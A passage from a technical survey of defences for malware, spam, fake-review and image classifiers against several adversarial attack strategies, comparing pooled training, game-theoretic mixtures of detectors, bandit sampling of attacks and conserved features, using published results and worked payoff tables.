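4. The same is true with the classes swapped, so the average error over both attacks and both classes is at least one half.

They prove a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts of an image.

The proof holds only if attackers alter inputs from both classes. Attackers who want to evade a malware detector usually alter only malicious files, in which case the impossibility result no longer holds. Suppose +1 means malicious, p₀ = 0.99 and α = 3, and let the detector flag a file if either the strong clue or the sum of the weak clues looks malicious. It catches about 99% or more of the files from either attacker, with a false-positive rate of about 1.1%. Some conflict remains because each such rule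 adds false alarms. An attacker who makes both changes to the same file also evades the detector about 99% of the time.

The experiments with real images are more directly relevant, because they measure the pooled row of a payoff table. Tramèr and Boneh pool attacks in two ways. With "average" training, the loss for each image is the mean of its losses under all the attacks, which is the pooled objective with equal weights. With "max" training, it is the loss under whichever attack does the most damage to that image:

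$$L_{\text{avg}}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(a_j(x)),y\big),\qquad L_{\text{max}}(x)=\max_{j}\,L\big(f_\theta(a_j(x)),y\big)$$

Max training prepares the classifier for an attacker who tries every strategy on each input. Training for the worst mixture instead uses one set of strategy probabilities for all inputs.

The table below gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent. The first column counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under both attacks. The last row gives the best accuracy a single classifier could achieve if it matched each specialist on that specialist's own attack.

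| Training | Right under both attacks | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ specialist | 16.4 | 44.9 |
| ℓ₁ specialist | 53.1 | 60.0 |
| Average | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| Max | 61.1 | 64.1 |
| No conflict | 66.2 | 68.6 |

Both pooled classifiers beat both specialists on either measure, but max training still falls about 5 points short of the no-conflict figures. The ℓ₁ specialist isn't far behind, so a defender who expected mainly ℓ₁ attacks could reasonably choose it. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the shortfall for ℓ∞ changes and rotations was 7.6 points when the classifier had to get each image right under both attacks. But each specialist got almost nothing right under the other attack. By the break-even rule, the rotation specialist would beat the max-trained classifier only if rotations made up more than about 91% of attacks, and the ℓ∞ specialist only if ℓ∞ changes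 made up more than about 98%. Pooling can therefore be the better choice even when there is a real trade-off between robustness to different attacks.

The CIFAR-10 results are more worrying for pooling. The pooled classifiers got every training image right under attack, but much of what they learned didn't carry over to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the classifiers may have memorised examples because they couldn't learn features that resist both attacks.

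On MNIST, pooling ℓ∞, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks (ℓ₂ attacks limit the straight-line distance from the original) produced a classifier that seemed robust against gradient-based attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. The classifier had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks had no gradient to follow. Training on ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ attacks alone appeared to give genuine robustness to the type used. A defender who pools attacks should therefore test the detector with methods other than those that produced the training data.

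Pooling separate attacks also left the classifiers vulnerable to combinations of them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker ℓ∞ change with a smaller rotation, the max-trained classifier's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Combining ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ changes caused a much smaller additional drop in accuracy, which matches their theory for classifiers that are nearly linear around each image.

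### What later work has changed

Two attacks can have very little in common without conflicting. In *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020) prove that when ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ limits allow sets of changes with equal volume, the share of volume the sets have in common shrinks towards zero as the number of pixel values grows. Covering one set therefore guarantees almost nothing about the other. Real attacks aren't spread evenly through these sets, but the small overlap is still a reason to pool them.

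Their CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that pooling these attacks lowers accuracy only a little. The classifier trained only on ℓ∞ attacks was 43% accurate against them, and the one trained only on ℓ₂ attacks was 52% accurate against those. A classifier trained on one of the two attacks, chosen at random for each image, was 40% accurate against ℓ∞ attacks and 55% against ℓ₂ attacks, 3 points below the first classifier and 3 points above the second. The main loss was on unaltered images, where accuracy fell from 85% to 80%.

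Pooling also takes less computation than it used to. Tramèr and Boneh considered the computation their methods required an open problem, because every additional attack adds work for each image. In Wang and colleagues' tests with 21 attacks, averaging the losses from all of them at every step took about 47,000 seconds, while picking one attack at random took about 2,400. The weighted accuracy on CIFAR-10 was practically the same, at 51.46% and 51.41%. A defender with many attack strategies to cover can therefore sample from the pool without losing much accuracy, at least when training starts from a classifier that is already robust to one kind of attack, as it did in these tests.

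The conflicts between attacks remain. Wang and colleagues took a classifier trained on ℓ∞ attacks, trained it further on one attack at a time and measured how its accuracy changed under each attack. Overall, the losses outweighed the gains. Training on small pixel changes improved robustness to most of the other attacks, such as simulated weather, but training on most of those others reduced robustness to small pixel changes. Pooling the attacks worked better than training on each in turn. As they added more types of attack to the pool, average accuracy rose steadily, but accuracy against small pixel changes fell slightly. Adding one group of attacks (fog, texture and edge distortions) also slightly reduced robustness to two other groups.

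Newer training methods are meant to close the remaining gap. *Generalist++* (2025) compares its method with training on averaged losses and with MSD, E-AT and RAMP, three methods designed for several limits at once. *S2O* (2026) adds a term based on the statistics of a network's weights to an existing method of this kind. It claims the best results so far on "union accuracy", the share of images that a classifier gets right under ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ attacks alike. Such claims are hard to compare because papers define "union" differently. In *Generalist++*, it means the average of the accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ attacks, which can be much higher than the share of images classified correctly under both.

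The gap has narrowed most when attacks differ only in strength. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, train a single network that takes the expected strength of the attack as an additional input and adjusts its internal features accordingly. The table compares its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the accuracy of specialists and an ordinary network trained on a uniform mixture of strengths. The column headings give the largest permitted change to a pixel value, in units of 1/255.

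| Network | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for each strength | 95.1 | 86.8 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 43.1 |
| Ordinary network, mixed strengths | 87.6 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 67.0 | 39.2 |
| Adjustable network, given the true strength | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 |
| Adjustable network, always set to 8 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 | 45.2 |

Given the true strength, the adjustable network matches or beats the specialists on attacked images and comes close on unaltered ones. A defender who doesn't know the strength can leave the network set to 8. At that setting, it beats the ordinary pooled network at the three highest strengths and comes within 0.2 points of it at the other two, but scores nearly 8 points below the specialist on unaltered images. The results were less consistent on other datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a larger network, the adjustable version scored 21.8%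 against the strongest attack, compared with the specialist's 39.6%.

Hou and Liu leave the problem of estimating an unknown strength to future work. The same approach would be harder to apply to unknown strategies. Strengths lie on a single scale, so a defender who is unsure can prepare for the strongest attack, which also helps against weaker ones. Strategies such as packing a file and renaming its sections don't lie on any such scale, so the defender has no strongest strategy to prepare for.

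## The case for training against the worst mix of strategies

A defender usually can't rank attack strategies from weakest to strongest, but can still prepare for whichever one would do the most damage. An attacker who can study the detector will move to the strategy it handles worst, so the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to how much weight each strategy should get in training. The defender should instead look for the detector, or the random choice among several detectors, that does best against the attacker's most damaging response.

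### Solving the payoff table as a game

Suppose the defender has the three specialists from the invented payoff table and draws one of them at random for each file. Let qᵢ be the probability of drawing detector i, and let Dᵢⱼ be its detection rate against strategy j. The defender wants the lowest detection rate across the strategies to be as high as possible:

$$\max_{q}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_i q_i D_{ij}$$

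This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. To solve it, call the three probabilities a, b and c, and look for values that leave the attacker no reason to prefer one strategy over another:

$$95a+45b+30c\;=\;40a+95b+50c\;=\;35a+40b+95c,\qquad a+b+c=1$$

The solution is to draw specialist A 37% of the time, B 26% and C 36% (rounded). The defender then catches 58.2% of attacks whichever strategy the attacker uses, while the best single specialist catches only 40% against the strategy it handles worst. The false-positive rate stays at 1% because every specialist has that rate. Drawing each specialist equally often would still catch at least 56.7% of attacks, so the exact probabilities matter less than drawing at random.

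The attacker's matching solution is to use strategy A 36% of the time, B 30% and C 34%. Against this mixture, each specialist catches 58.2%, so the defender can't do better by favouring one of them. The two mixtures are therefore an equilibrium. For larger tables, the defender can find the solution with standard linear programming software.

The pooled detector catches 85%, 82% and 80% of attacks from the three strategies. With it included, the best draw now uses the pooled detector about 96% of the time and specialist C about 4%, which guarantees a detection rate of at least 80.6%. The pooled detector alone guarantees 80%. This 0.6-point gain is smaller than the standard error of a detection rate measured on 1,000 files, so a defender with this table may as well deploy only the pooled detector.

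But if the three strategies conflict and the pooled detector catches only 60%, 55% and 50% of their attacks, the random draw among specialists guarantees a catch rate 8 points higher than the pooled detector alone. Adding the pooled detector to the draw doesn't help, because it catches only 55.1% of attacks from the attacker's equilibrium mixture. The random draw is most useful when no single detector can cover every strategy well.

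### What random choice relies on

Random choice works because the attacker has to commit to an altered file before knowing which detector will examine it. If Δ(x) is the set of versions of file x that the attacker can make, the chance that the best of them gets through is

$$\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)}\ \sum_i q_i\,\mathbf{1}\big[f_i\text{ labels }x'\text{ benign}\big]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if detector i misses that version and 0 otherwise.

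For example, suppose an attacker can get 70% of files past either of two detectors. For 20% of files, one version fools both detectors. For another 40%, the attacker can fool either detector but needs a different version for each. A further 10% can get past only the first detector, and another 10% only the second. If the defender picks a detector at random with equal odds, the first group always gets through and the other three groups get through half the time. The evasion rate is 20 + 20 + 10 = 50%, down from 70%. The entire reduction comes from the 40% of files that need different versions, so drawing between two detectors with the same weaknesses would not lower the evasion rate.

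For the same reason, the 58.2% guarantee is somewhat cautious. If each entry in the payoff table comes from the best attack on that one detector, an attacker facing the draw can't do better than the average of those entries, and will do worse whenever the detectors need different versions. But if the generators used to fill the table missed some evasions, the true rate could be lower than 58.2%.

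Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. Suppose specialist A misses a particular altered file and the other two catch it. The file gets through 37% of the time on one submission. If the defender draws a new specialist for each submission, the chance of at least one success is 75% after three submissions and 90% after five. With the twenty queries that McFadden and colleagues gave their attacker, success is almost certain. A fixed detector doesn't have this weakness because it returns the same result every time for an identical file.

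The defender could randomly assign each sender one specialist and keep that assignment. An attacker might then submit test files to work out which specialist they face, and use the strategy it handles worst. They could also open new accounts until they get a favourable assignment. Random choice is safest where each attempt takes a lot of money or effort, or where the first alarm ends the attack.

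A defender who can run all three specialists on every file could instead flag a file if any of them does. This catches at least 95% of attacks from each strategy, but the false-positive rate could be as high as 3%. Bringing it back to 1% means raising the thresholds, and the payoff table doesn't show how much that would reduce detection. The reduction is worth measuring before settling on a random draw, which discards the other two detectors' outputs.

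### Randomised detectors in theory and in tests

The defender can also draw the detector's parameters from a continuous range instead of choosing from a short list. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) study such a game in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*. The defender chooses a probability distribution over the detector's weights, and the attacker chooses one over altered inputs. Each tries to minimise an expected loss. The attacker's loss includes a penalty for changing the data, so the game isn't zero-sum.

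They prove that an equilibrium exists if both expected costs are continuous and each is quasi-convex in that player's own choices, which rules out separate valleys in the cost. The equilibrium is unique under stricter conditions, which the defender can meet by increasing the penalties on large detector weights or on changes to the data. But Rota Bulò and colleagues warn that increasing these penalties may be counterproductive. For example, a heavy penalty on changes weakens the simulated attacker, so the detector trains against attacks that are too mild.

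The tests used linear detectors for spam and malicious PDFs, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The spam detectors recorded which of 1,000 words an email contained. The PDF detectors recorded which of 114 keywords a file contained, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. The attacker knew the detector exactly and made the most damaging changes up to a limit, rather than playing the equilibrium strategy. On both tasks, the randomised method was more robust than an ordinary linear detector and an earlier game-based method without randomisation. In the PDF test, it caught slightly fewer of the malicious files that had not been altered.

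These results are weaker evidence for randomisation than they may seem. InvarSVM, an older method that trains against worst-case changes to a limited number of features without randomisation, also improved robustness on both tasks. For spam, Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the improvement to more even weights, which force the attacker to change more words, and they leave the role of randomisation open. They also tuned every method on separate validation data for robustness to the kind of attack used in the test, so that attack wasn't entirely new to the detectors.

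### Adjusting the weights during training

A defender who wants a single detector can build the worst mix into its training. If Lⱼ(θ) is the average loss against strategy j, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{p}\ \sum_j p_j\,L_j(\theta)$$

where the weights pⱼ are at least 0 and add up to 1. For any fixed detector, the maximum puts all the weight on the strategy with the highest loss. But refitting on that strategy alone would produce a specialist, and the attacker would simply move to another column. A more stable procedure changes the weights gradually:

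1. Give every strategy the same weight.
2. Fit the detector to the weighted training data.
3. Run each strategy against the new detector and measure its evasion rate Eⱼ.
4. Multiply each weight by exp(ηEⱼ), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose three strategies have equal weights and evasion rates of 10%, 20% and 40%. With η = 2, their new weights are about 25%, 30% and 45%. The detector now trains more on the strategy it handles worst, but still trains on the other two.

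Suppose that each fit in step 2 gives the best possible detector for the current weights. Then, by a standard result about this update rule, after T rounds with m strategies and a suitable η, drawing at random from all T detectors comes within √(ln m / (2T)) of the best achievable worst-case detection rate. For three strategies and a margin of 5 percentage points, T is about 220. That many rounds of retraining would take a lot of compute, though fewer may be enough in practice.

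The result applies to the random draw, not to the last detector, which may have a weakness against one strategy that later rounds would have corrected. If the training loss is convex in the parameters, the defender can instead average the parameters of all the detectors. The averaged detector's loss on each strategy is then no higher than the detectors' average loss on it. The training loss of neural networks isn't convex, so averaging the networks' parameters could produce a bad detector.

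Several published methods put the weights inside the average over inputs, so that each input has its own worst mix. Without further restrictions, this is the same as max training. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2021) proves this equivalence and then adds a penalty that pulls the weights, which it calls domain weights, towards equality:

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i F_i-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(w_i-\frac1K\Big)^2$$

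Here Fᵢ is the loss under attack i, K is the number of attacks, and γ sets how strongly the method pulls the weights toward equal values. With two attacks, the first gets a weight of ½ + (F₁ − F₂)/(2γ), limited to the range 0 to 1. If the losses are 3 and 1 and γ is 4, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Setting γ to 0 gives max training, and a very large γ gives average training. The method alternates between updating the classifier and taking several steps to update both the weights and the altered images.

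*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) combines the attacks themselves, using a method called multi steepest descent. Max training runs each attack separately from start to finish and keeps the most damaging result. Multi steepest descent instead tries one step of each attack from the current image, keeps the step that raises the loss most, and repeats from there. The combined attack can therefore begin with an ℓ∞ step and switch to an ℓ₁ step if that has become more damaging. The final image is still within the limit of whichever attack supplied the last step.

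The table gives accuracies in percent on MNIST. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack.

| Training | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ₂ attacks | ℓ₁ attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| Max | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Multi steepest descent | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |
| Domain weights | 76.1 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 64.1 |

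Max training is designed to raise accuracy under all attacks, shown in the last column, yet it does much worse there than either newer method. On CIFAR-10, it reached 34.9%, below even average training's 40.6%. Multi steepest descent reached 47.0%, mainly by raising accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, the type average training handled worst, from 42.5% to 48.0%. Against each of the other attack types, it was no more than a point less accurate than average training.

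Maini and colleagues attribute the poor results to training that settles on a bad compromise between the attacks. When they searched over training settings on MNIST and tested against a shorter list of attacks, max training exceeded 40% accuracy in only 10% of the settings, whereas multi steepest descent exceeded 50% in about 40% of them. Most of the failures appeared only under an attack that doesn't use gradients. The defender therefore has to be able to optimise the right objective as well as choose it.

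The results for domain weights depend on the test. Under AutoAttack, which neither method trained on, domain weights still beat multi steepest descent against all attacks together, 59.3% to 55.9%. They led by about 18 points against ℓ∞ attacks but trailed by 4 against ℓ₂ and by nearly 10 against ℓ₁. A defender who expected mainly ℓ₁ attacks should prefer multi steepest descent, even though its worst-case result is lower.

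### Sampling attacks instead of running them all

All of these methods run every attack at every training step. Wang and colleagues run only one attack per step by treating the choice of attack as a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Each attack corresponds to a slot machine.

The reward has two parts. One measures how quickly the loss under an attack has been falling in recent steps that used it. The other gives an attack credit or blame for changes in the losses under other attacks, in proportion to how often training used it in between. If Rⱼ is the reward for attack j, Nⱼ the number of times training has used it and N the total number of picks, its score is

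$$e^{10R_j}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_j}}$$

The second term raises the score of attacks that training has rarely used. The chance of picking an attack is proportional to its score times an importance weight set by the defender.

The table gives the weighted average accuracy, in percent, under 21 attacks. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. E-AT picks an attack more often when the classifier is less accurate against it, so it is closest to training against the worst mix of strategies.

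| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 51.41 | 27.53 | 55.91 | 2,387 |
| E-AT | 51.50 | 27.62 | 56.32 | 2,391 |
| Bandit sampling | 51.79 | 27.99 | 57.76 | 2,408 |
| Average of all attacks | 51.46 | 27.43 | 56.33 | 47,241 |
| PCGrad (all attacks) | 52.07 | 28.14 | 57.58 | 47,824 |

Bandit sampling performs nearly as well as PCGrad, and slightly better on SVHN, in about a twentieth of the time. It beats random sampling by less than half a point on the first two datasets and by 1.85 points on SVHN. Its standard deviation across five runs was between 0.35 and 0.67 points, so only the improvement over random sampling on SVHN is clear.

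E-AT did little better than random sampling on average and lost about a point of accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. But averages are the wrong test for a method that concentrates on the attacks the classifier handles worst. Bandit sampling rewards progress rather than high loss. If an attack stays damaging however much the classifier trains on it, E-AT keeps returning to it, while bandit sampling tends to move on. Moving on saves effort but may leave the classifier as weak against its worst attack as before.

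Zhang and colleagues define a minimax game for detectors of malware, spam and malicious network traffic, but consider it too computationally demanding to solve directly, so they look for one fixed set of training weights. They retrain a detector with some trial weights, measure its DSR_all (its score against a try-all attacker, which is a harsher test than the worst mix), and use a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next weights to try. They report that the resulting detectors resist several attacks at once as well as adaptive blends of them.

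### Nash-Detect

The clearest experiment with an attacker who mixes strategies is about fake reviews. *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning* (Dou, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes Nash-Detect, which trains a combination of five existing detectors against a simulated spammer who posts five-star reviews to promote chosen businesses on Yelp.

The spammer has five strategies. Four post from established accounts, which Dou and colleagues call elite accounts and define as having more than ten reviews. One picks these accounts at random, and the other three, IncBP, IncDS and IncPR, pick the ones that look least suspicious to a particular kind of detector. The fifth strategy, Singleton, opens a new account for every review.

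The five detectors look for different signs of fraud. Fraudar searches for unusually dense groups of accounts that review the same businesses, and fBox for small groups of suspicious links. GANG and SpEagle spread suspicion through the network of accounts and reviews, and Prior scores accounts by their behaviour.

The payoff is an estimate of the damage done by reviews that the detector misses, instead of the number missed:

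$$\text{damage}=0.035\times(\text{change in average rating})+0.036\times(\text{change in average elite rating})$$

The coefficients come from an earlier study of how Yelp ratings affect revenue. A fake review from an elite account raises both terms, while one from a new account raises only the first. For four of the five detectors, catching 80% of the fake reviews instead of none reduced the damage only slightly, because the reviews they caught were mostly the less harmful ones.

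Dou and colleagues give the following payoff table for YelpChi, the smallest of their three datasets. Each figure is the total damage, so lower is better for the defender.

| Detector | IncBP | IncDS | IncPR | Random | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANG | 4.89 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 0.53 |
| SpEagle | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 0.59 |
| fBox | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 0.58 |
| Fraudar | 1.42 | 4.90 | 3.07 | 4.90 | 0.58 |
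| Prior | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 0.59 |

Drawing one of these detectors at random wouldn't help. Before rounding, the largest figure in Fraudar's row is 4.8962, against the Random strategy, and this is also the smallest figure in the Random column. A spammer who always uses Random therefore does at least that much damage whichever detector the defender draws, and a defender who always uses Fraudar limits the damage to that amount. So the game has a solution in pure strategies, but that solution leaves the defender almost unprotected.

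Nash-Detect can do better because it adds the detectors' scores together. A weighted sum of scores is a new detector, which may catch reviews that every detector in the table misses. Training runs for 50 rounds, each as follows:

1. For each target business, the simulated spammer draws a strategy using its current probabilities and posts fake reviews.
2. The combined detector ranks all reviews by the weighted sum of the five scores and removes the most suspicious 1%.
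3. The program calculates the damage from the fake reviews that remain.
4. The spammer raises the probabilities of the strategies that did more damage.
5. The defender adjusts the weights so that the most damaging missed reviews get higher scores.

Training changes only the five weights, not the underlying detectors. During training, the probability of Singleton fell, while those of the other four strategies kept fluctuating and none was clearly the most probable. The defender's weights shifted steadily towards the stronger detectors, with a high weight for Fraudar and a low one for fBox.

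The three datasets differ mainly in size. The simulated spammer posts 450 fake reviews among about 67,000 real ones in YelpChi, 1,800 among 359,000 in YelpNYC and 9,000 among 609,000 in YelpZip. Removing 1% of reviews could eliminate every fake in the first two datasets. In YelpZip, 1% is only about 6,200 reviews, so even a perfect ranking would leave some 2,800 fakes in place.

Throughout training, the spammer's current mixture did less damage to Nash-Detect than the best pure strategy does to a single detector. This also held when the spammer posted more slowly with less extreme ratings, when the fake reviews were negative, and when Dou and colleagues removed any one strategy or detector. But the comparison favors Nash-Detect, because it sets a mixed attack against a worst-case pure one. Fraudar alone would pass the same test without any game-based training. Going by the YelpChi table,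 an equal mix of the five strategies would do about 2.97 damage to it, far below its worst case of 4.90.

The deployment test is fairer. Dou and colleagues gave the spammer new accounts, drew the five strategies equally often and repeated the test ten times. Nash-Detect had the lowest average damage on YelpChi and YelpNYC, ahead of each detector used alone and all five detectors weighted equally. Fraudar did better on YelpZip. Dou and colleagues explain that more of the test accounts there had over 100 reviews, which created large dense groups that Fraudar finds easily. They recommend training on a wider variety of accounts.

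This supports tuning the weights for an attacker who uses all five strategies equally often, but it doesn't establish the larger claim that Nash-Detect withstands any mixture. Against a fixed detector, no mixture does more damage than the worst single strategy, so running the finished detector against each of the five separately would test that claim. Dou and colleagues publish such figures for the original detectors but not for Nash-Detect.

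### When the worst mix is unlikely

Training against the worst case can sacrifice a lot of overall detection to protect against a rare strategy. Suppose the payoff table also includes a strategy D that every detector mostly misses. Specialists A and B each catch 5% of its attacks, specialist C catches 10% and the pooled detector 6%. The worst-case solution is now to use specialist C all the time, because it catches 4 percentage points more of D's attacks than the pooled detector. If D makes up 1% of attacks and the other three strategies are equally common, specialist C catches 57.9% of all attacks and the pooled detector 81.6%.

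The defender can avoid this trap by minimising the detector's largest shortfall from the best available detector for each strategy, so that a strategy nobody can stop no longer dominates the choice. The pooled detector's largest shortfall is 15 points, against strategy C, while specialist C's is 65 points, against strategy A.

Attackers' aims can also differ from what a zero-sum game assumes. A spammer wants to sell something with little effort, and may not use the most evasive message if an easier one gets through often enough. Rota Bulò and colleagues note that zero-sum models can produce overly pessimistic detectors for this reason.

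A defender with some knowledge of likely attackers can use a Bayesian game, which assigns probabilities to different types of attacker. Let πₜ be the probability of type t, and let Sₜ be the set of strategies that this type can use. If each type chooses its most damaging strategy, the defender solves

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_t \pi_t\ \min_{j\in S_t}\ \sum_i q_i D_{ij}$$

If there is only one attacker type and it can use every strategy, this is the worst-mix problem. If each type can use only one strategy, the objective is the ordinary average detection rate. The defender's beliefs about the attacker's type determine where the objective falls between these two cases.

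Suppose most attackers always use strategy A, while the rest are adaptive: they study the detector and use the strategy it catches least often. If 10% of attackers are adaptive, specialist A catches 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 35 = 89% of attacks, and the pooled detector catches 84.5%. The pooled detector is better when more than about 18% of attackers are adaptive. The defender may not know the true share, but judging whether it is above or below 18% can be easier than estimating it exactly.

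The defender's beliefs about attackers can also be wrong, or the defence itself can make them out of date. Attackers who always used strategy A may start to adapt once a specialist detector catches 95% of their files. It is therefore safer to apply the 18% threshold to the share of attackers who could adapt than to the share who already have.

No choice of weights or beliefs protects against a strategy missing from the table. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that a spammer may use one that Nash-Detect never trained on. If attackers found a new strategy that each of the three specialists catches only 20% of the time, choosing among them at random would also catch it 20% of the time, and the 58.2% guarantee would no longer hold. Unless the defender also trains a new detector, adding a strategy to the table can only lower the guaranteed detection rate or leave it unchanged. A guarantee calculated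 from a short list is therefore likely to be too high.

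## Strategies missing from training, and features an attacker cannot change

Specialists, pooled detectors and random draws among detectors all depend on attacks the defender already has. Real attackers may use different attacks, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* calls training on an assumed set of changes inherently limited for this reason. In published tests on unfamiliar attacks, some hardened detectors stop nearly all the attacks and others miss nearly all of them. Much of this apparent disagreement disappears when the tests are grouped by what was unfamiliar about the attack.

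### New rules and new capabilities

An attacker can surprise the defender by using a new rule to choose among familiar changes, or by making a change that isn't on the defender's list.

Let V\*(C) be the evasion rate of the best possible rule for choosing from C, the list of changes that the defender trained against. As Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out, no new rule for choosing from C can beat it. But for any longer list C′ that contains C,

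$$V^*(C)\;\le\;V^*(C')$$

because an attacker with the longer list can ignore the additions. A low V\*(C) puts no upper limit on V\*(C′), just as training against appended bytes gives no guarantee against renamed sections.

The earlier comparison between REPLICANT and APG tested a new rule, since both attacks chose from the same gadgets. The leave-one-out tests of deepfake detectors came closer to testing a new rule too, because every method worked within the same limit on pixel changes.

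### Giving the attacker new gadgets

McFadden and colleagues also tested attackers that gain new capabilities after a detector is hardened. They hardened detectors against attacks that could use only half of the gadgets, the pieces of harmless code that both attacks insert into malware. They then attacked the hardened detectors with the same half, and repeated the attacks each time they added another tenth of the full set, until the attacker had every gadget. The attackers had white-box access throughout.

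REPLICANT got 8.7% of files past the detectors hardened on its own attacks when it used only the familiar half of the gadgets, and 91.3% when it used all of them. Against the detectors hardened on APG, using all the gadgets raised its evasion rate from 49.5% to 96.1%.

REPLICANT's evasion rate was 9.9% when the defender had trained on all the gadgets and 91.3% when half of them were missing from training. REPLICANT could use all the gadgets in both cases, so the difference comes from the missing gadgets, not from the attacker's wider choice alone.

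The advantage of training on REPLICANT, the stronger attack, over training on APG shrank as the list grew. At first, detectors hardened on REPLICANT let through about 41 percentage points fewer of its attacks than those hardened on APG. By the end, the difference was about 5 points. Against APG's attacks, the two kinds of detector came to perform similarly.

A linear detector shows how this can happen. If feature i has weight wᵢ, and inserting gadget g switches on a set of new features F(g), the score changes by

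$$\Delta s=\sum_{i\in F(g)} w_i$$

Retraining raises this sum for the gadgets in the training attacks until inserting them no longer helps. Those attacks provide little signal for changing the weights of features that only other gadgets switch on. If each of these other gadgets lowers the score by 0.1, an attacker needs 30 of them to hide an app that is 3 points above the threshold, and REPLICANT can insert up to 100.

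Like the other gadgets, the withheld ones came from harmless apps and could only add features. The test therefore shows that the detectors can fail against unseen gadgets of a familiar kind, but not how they would handle a different kind of change, such as encrypting part of the app. The 91.3% is closer to a worst case than to a forecast, since few outsiders would have white-box access.

### Keeping robustness as malware changes

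Malware also changes for reasons unrelated to any one detector, so a detector that is never updated gets worse at recognising it. A common remedy is active learning, in which experts label the new files that the detector classifies with the least confidence and the defender retrains on them. McFadden and colleagues simulated this over three years with 400 apps a month. They also tried adding new REPLICANT attacks, made from each month's malware, to the monthly update. The table gives averages over the whole period, in percent.

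| Detector | F1 on unaltered apps | Evasion rate, white-box attacker | Evasion rate, black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Monthly labels | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Hardened once | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hardened once, then monthly labels | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Monthly labels and fresh attacks | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Monthly label updates nearly doubled the F1 score but hardly affected evasion. When a hardened detector received the same updates, its white-box evasion rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%, probably because training on unattacked apps makes the detector rely again on features that separate ordinary apps well, including some that attackers can change. Adding fresh attacks to each update kept the evasion rate at 0.6% and lowered F1 by less than a point.

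But the attackers' policies in this test came from the original training period and never learned from the hardened or updated detectors. When McFadden and colleagues trained new white-box policies against detectors hardened in the same way, the evasion rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.1% here. The comparison is rough because the two tests cover different periods, but the 0.6% doesn't measure robustness to an adaptive attacker. The attackers also had no new gadgets. Only the apps were new, so the test shows how to preserve existing robustness rather than how to extend it.

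### Features the attacker has to keep

A defender who can't list every attack strategy may still be able to identify features that attackers can't change without giving up their goal. Tong and colleagues define a conserved feature as one where changing it alone would break the malicious behaviour. One example is the feature that records whether a PDF has a script set to run when the file opens. If the attack depends on that script, removing it makes the file harmless.

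Let S be the set of conserved features. The attacker may change everything else, so the set of possible altered versions is

$$\Delta_S(x)=\{x' : x'_i=x_i \text{ for every } i\in S\}$$

A detector that uses only features in S gives the same output for every x′ in this set. If it catches the original file, it also catches every altered version, whichever rule the attacker follows, including versions made with changes nobody has thought of, as long as those changes leave S alone. This approach allows for any change that would not break the attack, rather than only the listed changes that ordinary retraining considers.

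Tong and colleagues find the conserved features by experiment:

1. Delete each object from a malicious PDF in turn, and run the result in a sandbox. If the file still does harm, the feature for that object isn't conserved.
2. Replace each remaining object with one from a harmless PDF, and run the file again. Keep the feature only if the replacement also stops the harm.
3. Repeat this for other malicious files and combine the lists. Drop a feature if the files that could do without it outnumber those that needed it by at least three to one.

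The procedure left only 8 conserved features out of 6,087 for SL2013, a detector that records which paths exist in a PDF's internal structure. It left 7 of 961 for SL2013's successor, Hidost, and 4 of 135 for a yes-or-no version of PDFRate, which looks at content and metadata.

Ordinary statistics wouldn't have found the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues limited a linear detector to eight features from SL2013's list, only three of those selected were conserved, and the selection had to grow to 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones. A feature can be useful on ordinary files only because attackers are careless. For example, malicious PDFs often lack an author's name, but an attacker can easily add one.

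### Testing conserved features

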